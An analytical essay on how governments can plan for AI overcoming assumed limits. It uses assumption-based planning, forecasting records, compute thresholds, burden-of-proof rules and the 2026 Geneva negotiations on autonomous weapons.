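The NCSC deserves more credit than its two misses suggest. One way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If "unlikely" meant 30 per cent, the forecast about automated attacks scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, and a forecast that the attack was certain not to happen would have scored 1, the worst possible result. A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. The NCSC's clearer mistake was to follow a sensible probability with a flat statement that skilled people "will need" to stay involved, which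 is probably what a busy reader would remember.

The claim that AI cannot break encryption may be hard to judge for some time. Reuters reported, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The agency was also considering rules that would give it the first look at any important finding. If the pause lasts, a year without new published attacks will be very weak evidence that AI cannot find them, because the American companies best placed to try will have stopped, and laboratories abroad that continue may have no reason to announce a success.

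## Finding out what a policy loses when a limit falls

American officials seldom stated the assumption behind their timetable for replacing old encryption. RAND developed the best-known method for finding such assumptions in advance while working for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, but this became unreliable when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes RAND's method, which starts from an organisation's existing plan instead of a forecast.

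### The five steps

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. It is vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that show an assumption is starting to fail.
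4. Take shaping actions, which protect the assumption.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

People easily confuse the last two steps. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference using the example of someone who needs an unreliable car to get to a dinner. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

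In a study for the Army, Dewar and his colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of its future doctrine, eight of them unwritten. Among the examples they published, they considered only the unwritten ones arguably load-bearing, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would work. To find out what might break the assumptions, they asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before deciding what the Army should do. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, without requiring anyone to predict that it would.

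### The method applied to an invented rule

A defence ministry lets companies sell daily satellite radar images of the whole country. It permits this because its advisers say AI cannot find the army's mobile missile launchers under trees in such images. The ministry expects the rule to last ten years.

The written case for the rule mentions only the claim about AI. An outsider who reads it finds three more assumptions:

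| Assumption | If it failed | Vulnerable within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot find the launchers | The ministry would stop the sales | Yes |
| Enemies have too few analysts to search every image by eye | The ministry would stop the sales | Hardly |
| Buyers do not resell the images | Little would change while nobody could find the launchers | Yes |
| Enemies have no equally good satellites | Stopping the sales would no longer protect the launchers | Yes |

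The policy depends on the claim about software, and that claim could fail. Both the claim, which is a capability premise, and the assumption about enemy satellites need watching. If both fail, the launchers will lose their hiding places whether or not the ministry changes its rule.

A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The ministry could hide 20 launchers every spring and pay outsiders to look for them with the best available software. If the ministry would stop the sales once software could find ten, it should set the signpost lower, perhaps at four, to leave time to act. "Progress in image recognition" is too vague to be a signpost, and published results are little help because a foreign army would hide its best program.

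The ministry can make the launchers harder to find, although it cannot stop other countries improving their software. Its shaping actions might include using decoys and better nets, and moving the launchers between satellite passes.

Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by writing a story in which the assumption has already failed. In the story for this policy, an enemy knows where every launcher is, and officials wish they had built shelters and kept a list of who bought the images. They also wish they had delayed each sale by a month, because they cannot get back images they have already sold.

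A badly handled hedge can weaken a shaping action. Dewar and his colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. It is best to stand still and look fierce, and backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. If the ministry builds shelters openly, an enemy may conclude that the trees no longer hide the launchers, and so search harder for them.

The ministry can delay an action if it will take less time than the warning gives, or if officials could still complete it soon enough after the assumption had failed. If the shelters take five years to build and the spring exercise gives two years' warning, work on them should start now. An order to stop the sales can wait because it takes only a week to draft.

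### The arithmetic of revision lag

Nobody can count the surprises the method prevented, so its success is hard to show. Finding an assumption also may not be enough. In one case Dewar describes, a manufacturing company learned in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming, but the market turned before the company had fully considered what to do about a downturn.

Governments face the same problem when a limit of AI falls. If the limit has a chance h of falling each year, the chance that it falls within n years is:

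1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that the limit survives one year. With h = 0.1 and n = 10, the limit has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving and a 65 per cent chance of falling. An adviser's estimate that AI has only a one in ten chance of doing something this year is therefore poor support for a ten-year rule.

Revision lag is the time between a limit falling and a changed rule taking effect. If signposts give w years' warning before the limit falls, and officials immediately start a revision that takes r years, the lag, or unprotected period, is r − w years, or zero if that is negative. If nobody notices until two years after the limit falls, w is −2 and the lag is r + 2 years.

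The revision times in this table are rough assumptions:

| Type of rule | Time to revise | Unprotected with no warning | With 1 year's warning | With 3 years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule | 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| Ministry directive | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | None |
| Treaty | 10 years | 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |

Ten years may be optimistic for a treaty. The expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and still has no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Better signposts help most with directives, because a year or two of extra warning can close the whole gap. They help much less with treaties, where shortening the revision or not depending on the limit at all matters more.

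A ministry that checks its signposts only once a year will notice a change six months late on average, losing half of a one-year warning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). They want governments to follow several indicators in real time and to name explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. The tests that serve as indicators also stop being useful, since AI systems often reach the maximum scores on leading ones within two years.

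### Where a constant yearly chance misleads

The formula assumes that the limit is as likely to fall in the tenth year as in the first. That is often wrong, because progress can build up for years before it shows. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's models went from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that this led many people to expect meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 76 per cent.

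If the yearly chance of the limit falling starts at 2 per cent and doubles every year, it reaches 32 per cent in the fifth year, and the chance that the limit falls within the five years is 51 per cent. An official who assumed the yearly chance would stay at 2 per cent would put the five-year chance at only 10 per cent.

The yearly chance that a limit will fall can also be lower than it first seemed. Suppose a limit is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 20 per cent chance of falling each year. If it survives ten years of serious attempts to overcome it, the chance that it is permanent rises from 50 to about 90 per cent.

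Several limits can also fall together. A plan with ten vulnerable assumptions has 1,023 possible combinations of failures, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study each failure separately, with occasional exceptions. Assumptions about AI should probably be an exception, because neural networks improved translation, target recognition and driving within a few years of each other. A government that had based a separate policy on each of those limits would have had to revise all three policies at once.

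### How much warning forecasters have given

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political events. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions that now have answers.

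Four of the forecasts concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. A minister who ignored any probability below 10 per cent would have had no warning of the Olympiad result from either group.

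The participants were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. (Many questions concerned slow-moving trends or rare events that did not happen, which suited simple rules.)

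More recent forecasts of AI were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd explains that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

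AI researchers' forecasts were off by much more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one that its AI agents had found. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

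Test results gave more warning than the survey did. The olympiad result came 14 months before OpenAI's solution, and the 40 per cent score on FrontierMath came about nine months before. A government that had chosen either as a signpost would have had roughly a year, enough time to change a company rule but not a directive that takes two years to change. But the right signpost is easier to choose in hindsight. Todd, for example, had suspected that there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

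Expert opinion can also change faster than policy. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart.

### Forecasts of progress that did not come

Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent.

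If progress came at three-quarters of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would happen about eight months late. A planner who relied on this scenario would still have made a much smaller mistake than one who relied on the researchers' date of 2054.

Bolder promises did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that of five prominent predictions whose deadlines had passed, only the one about a gold medal at the olympiad came true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its score reflects well-publicized forecasts more than forecasting in general. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18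 months.

Many of the underestimates concerned test scores, while several of the overestimates concerned AI replacing people at work. A ministry should therefore ask which kind of progress its policy depends on. One good program in an enemy's hands would be enough to undermine the policy on satellite images, even if no ordinary company ever used anything like it.

### The cost of a false alarm

Preparing for an ability that never arrives wastes money and may do other harm. A simple test for whether to prepare is:

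break-even chance = cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

Suppose that shelters for the launchers cost $30 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million if software became able to find the launchers. The shelters are worth building if the chance of that happening is above 15 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent each year, the limit has a 65 per cent chance of falling within ten years, and the ministry should build them. If it is 1 per cent each year, the ten-year chance is just under 10 per cent, and the ministry should not. With the same 15 per cent threshold, officials who relied on the experts' average forecast in the 2022 tournament would have prepared, while those who relied on the superforecasters' average would not.

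Signposts also give false alarms. Suppose that in 10 years out of 100 a limit is about to fall, and that a signpost gives the alarm in eight of them. If it also goes off in a fifth of the other 90 years, it gives 18 false alarms, and only eight of its 26 alarms are real. The sensible first response to an alarm is therefore a step that is easy to carry out and reverse, such as another test. A ministry that banned image sales after every alarm would take useful pictures away from farmers and flood planners, and officials would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

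Preparations that are hard to reverse need stronger evidence. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists because they expected AI to replace them by 2021, they would now be short of radiologists, and a new medical graduate needs at least five years to qualify as one.

Other preparations are useful even if the limit never falls. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, call these "no-regret steps". The oil company Shell took hedges close to these when it considered a possible collapse in energy prices. According to Dewar and colleagues, it cut the cost of a planned gas platform and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The ministry could take a similar precaution by keeping a list of who buys the images, which would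 cost very little and also help to catch an ordinary spy.

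## Rules that do not need the limit, and rules that move with it

Signposts cannot do much about how long a treaty takes to revise, but officials can write the rule differently from the start. A capability-independent rule has a justification that no advance in AI affects. A case-by-case standard keeps the same wording, but people apply it separately to each new machine. A trigger rule takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level. Officials can also reverse the burden of proof, so that safeguards apply until someone shows that a machine cannot do the dangerous thing.

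### Blinding lasers and nuclear decisions

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Its supporters argued that blinding people for life was cruel, not that lasers would do it poorly, and a Chinese company was already advertising a laser weapon for that purpose. Lasers have improved greatly since then, but this has not weakened the ban.

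Even this rule depends on a limit, though a medical one. The protocol defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight with "no prospect of recovery". If surgeons learned to repair burnt retinas, the ban would arguably no longer cover a laser that burnt them.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave no reason, so it is unclear whether their position depends on a limit of AI. Some people want human control because computers misread warning data, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's report of an American attack. That reason depends on how good the computer is, since a better one might not have made the mistake. Other reasons hold however good the software is. Some people think that only an accountable leader may decide to kill millions of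 people, and others want each country to be confident that the other has not handed the decision to software it cannot inspect.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which is much broader than the 2024 promise. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Such a rule may be easy to drop if it isn't written down, even though no advance in AI can undermine it.

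### What such a rule can cost

If machines become better than people at a task, a rule that reserves the task for people leads to worse results at that task. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 100 attacks and autonomous weapons would kill 6. A ban on the weapons would then result in four more civilian deaths per 100 attacks.

A supporter of the ban can reply that this comparison assumes the same number of attacks. Weapons that put no soldiers at risk make it easier to decide to attack, and if armies attacked twice as often, the more accurate machines would kill 12 civilians where the soldiers had killed 10. It would also be hard to limit an exception to accurate weapons, because each army tests its own.

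This reply does not always work. If the machines were much better and armies attacked no more often, the ban would lead to more deaths, and its supporters would have to argue that human responsibility or dignity justified them. It therefore makes sense to keep such rules narrow. Requiring a human decision before a nuclear launch probably does little harm, because the decision is so rare and so important, but requiring one before a ship's gun fires at each incoming missile could get the ship destroyed.

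### Standards applied case by case

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before development and again before the weapon enters service. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military needs. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) points out.

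The Pentagon is revising the directive again. Yu (2026) reported in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and that the department had not released one by late September. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

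Many states follow Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires them to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

Neither the directive nor Article 36 needs amending when AI overcomes a limit. Suppose a drone fails its review because it mistakes tractors for tanks. If tests three years later show that it no longer does, it can pass. Reviewers can also approve it for use in open desert but not near farms.

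The weakness is that "appropriate" has no minimum. As machines improve, officials can decide that less human judgement is appropriate, and they don't have to tell anyone outside. The reviews also depend on good testing, and the Pentagon cut back its independent testing office in 2025. Reviewers may also fall behind. If a company replaces its model every four months and a review takes eight, every model they approve will be two versions old.

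### Export thresholds for computers

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers, because foreign governments might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The table gives the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to sell to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

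| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government raised the threshold five times in two and a half years because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer that the government classed as a weapon. Any computer that passed the threshold automatically needed a licence, but officials had to decide when to change the threshold. A 1997 law also required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, and any change to that figure had to wait 180 days for Congress to consider it. If speeds double every 18 months, computers become 26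 per cent faster during that wait.

Officials used computer speed as a proxy for whether a buyer could design a bomb, which was harder to measure, but speed was a poor guide. American engineers had designed many warheads on computers much slower than the 1995 threshold. A buyer could also link slow computers together. Sixteen machines rated at 1,900 each add up to 30,400 in theory, although communication between them uses up some of that speed. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system of controls "ineffective".

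### Thresholds for training AI

Governments have since used a similar proxy for AI models, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In October 2023 an executive order by President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law it adopted that September. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

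A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. But that number leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including the quality of the data, the efficiency of the training method and how long the model works on each answer. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and better methods divide that number by three each year. By 2026, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

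In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed these models, even though Anthropic had not tried to evade any rule. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had recently contributed most to the growth in models' capabilities.

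The export threshold covered a growing number of harmless computers, so officials had to raise it. A training threshold meant to catch a fixed ability misses a growing number of dangerous models, so officials have to lower it. If they only want to watch the largest models, they may have to raise it instead. A legislature should therefore state which of these two purposes its training threshold serves before choosing a number.

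A rule can also name the ability itself, as OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity does. OpenAI's Astra model reached that threshold in August 2026. Such a rule does not go out of date as training methods improve, but it depends on the developer testing the model thoroughly, and it cannot take effect until there is a model to test. A sensible combination is to use the number of training operations to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. The European law similarly lets the Commission designate a model that is below the law's threshold for training operations. The Commission can also change that threshold without a new act of parliament.

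### Reversing the burden of proof

A trigger rule normally applies only after somebody shows that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic reversed this for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. The company's policy called for stricter protections on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the protections. They included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model.

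The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. For example, the largest laboratory trial of AI's help to novices was too small to settle whether AI doubled their chance of success on a typical task. Suppose a rule required safeguards for any model that doubled that chance. On this evidence, the rule would apply only if the burden of proof were reversed, so that safeguards were required unless a doubling had been ruled out.

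The choice also changes what developers gain from testing. If a small trial is inconclusive, the ordinary burden leaves the developer free of safeguards, while the reversed burden keeps them in place and so gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial.

A rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger does not have to be revised when AI passes the limit, so there is no delay in protection. The drawback is that some models have safeguards they do not need and refuse requests from honest biologists. As models improve, developers may never again be able to rule out the danger, and the safeguards would then become permanent. Somebody also has to decide what evidence is enough to rule it out. In this case Anthropic decided for itself, and a company that was losing customers over the filters might be tempted to accept weaker evidence.

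### The negotiating text in Geneva

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva expert group's draft on autonomous weapons at the start of 2026, combines several of these designs. Improvements in machines would affect some of its clauses very differently from others.

| Clause in the draft | Does it depend on what AI can do? | Effect if machines improve |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the weapons as those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Yes | The rules cover more weapons |
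| Prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Yes | The ban covers fewer weapons |
| Prohibits use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Yes | The ban covers fewer uses |
| Calls for human judgement and control to ensure lawful use | Yes, as worded | The justification weakens |
| Limits the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Partly | Armies can justify looser limits |
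| Calls for legal reviews and realistic tests | Only the results do | More weapons pass |
| Prohibits attacks on civilians | No | None |
| Keeps responsibility with people, not machines | No | None |

Many supporters of a treaty want human control for its own sake, so it is surprising that the draft called for it because it was "needed to ensure" that attacks complied with the law. A government whose machine complied better without human control could argue that this reason no longer applied. The clause on responsibility gives human control a firmer basis, because people can hardly be responsible for attacks they had no means of controlling.

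A weapon comes under the rules when it gains the ability set out in the definition. The group had already concluded in 2023 that any definition should take account of future technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. On 4 September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the definition was "framed in terms of capability". According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. Unlike the old British definition, this one will not exclude a weapon because its software lacks human understanding. The chair added that the definition still covers a weapon if commanders name only a class of targets and the machine chooses among them.

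### Proposals to ban weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted some rules that would not loosen as machines improved. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or coming near, and restricting the rest to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. These remain military objects however they are being used, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

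Both proposals would apply however accurate the weapons became, but some of the reasons for them depend on accuracy. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by killing soldiers who were surrendering. Better software might reduce that risk. The ICRC also feared that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons, a danger that does not shrink as the weapons improve. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) supported the same ban by citing both biased algorithms and the loss of human dignity. Its 2012 report had also combined the two kinds of reason.

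A ban can therefore outlast one of its reasons, provided its supporters state the others when they adopt it.

### The deletions of September 2026

The expert group had to agree on its final report by consensus, and delegations removed much of the text in the last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records that the chair cut a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had.

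More deletions followed in the final 15 hours. According to Yu, summarising a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable and reliable". Provisions on ethics and on human review of targets chosen by AI were also deleted. The Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive.

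The reliability requirement was probably the most useful of the clauses that depended on what AI can do. It would have let armies use the weapons once they had shown that the weapons worked well enough. Without it, the burden of proof is more likely to fall on those who want restrictions. Russia took that position a week later, saying it saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

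The group adopted its report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). It kept a requirement of human judgement and control, but Turkey stated for the record that this created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

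### What the review conference decided

A treaty seemed to have strong support before the review conference in November. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol.

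But the conference needed consensus, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, described the last night of the negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

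The conference adopted the weaker wording on 21 November, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The new mandate goes slightly further than the expert group's previous one, which was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations (2025)). Jurist reported that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. But the decision did not settle what the instrument would prohibit, or whether any prohibition would depend on how well the machines perform. A single state can still block agreement on any of these questions.

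### Expiry and review clauses

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless its makers renew it, and a review clause requires them to reconsider it by a set date. Both suit rules that are based on a limit of AI, because someone then has to check whether the limit still holds. California's law has a review clause. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that contain the 10²⁶-operation figure.

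These clauses work much less well when every state has a veto. Suppose the parties in Geneva banned autonomous weapons in towns because machines could not tell civilians from fighters, and agreed to review the ban after ten years. If the ban lapses unless everyone renews it, one state that wants the weapons can end it, even if the machines have not improved. If the ban continues unless everyone agrees to change it, one state can preserve it long after the machines have become safer than soldiers. The default will probably prevail, so the drafters have to decide which of these mistakes would be worse. For weapons that might kill civilians, continuing the ban seems the safer default.

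States can reduce the problem by using a separate procedure to update technical details. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex, which its members can change without amending the treaty. They try to reach consensus first but can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2019, the year after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, they added that family of chemicals. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put its tests and error rates in a similar annex, so that one state could not block an update.

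Governments that want binding rules can also leave the forum where others have a veto, as Løvold recommends. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997. Their treaty has more than 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, although landmines were still no better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.
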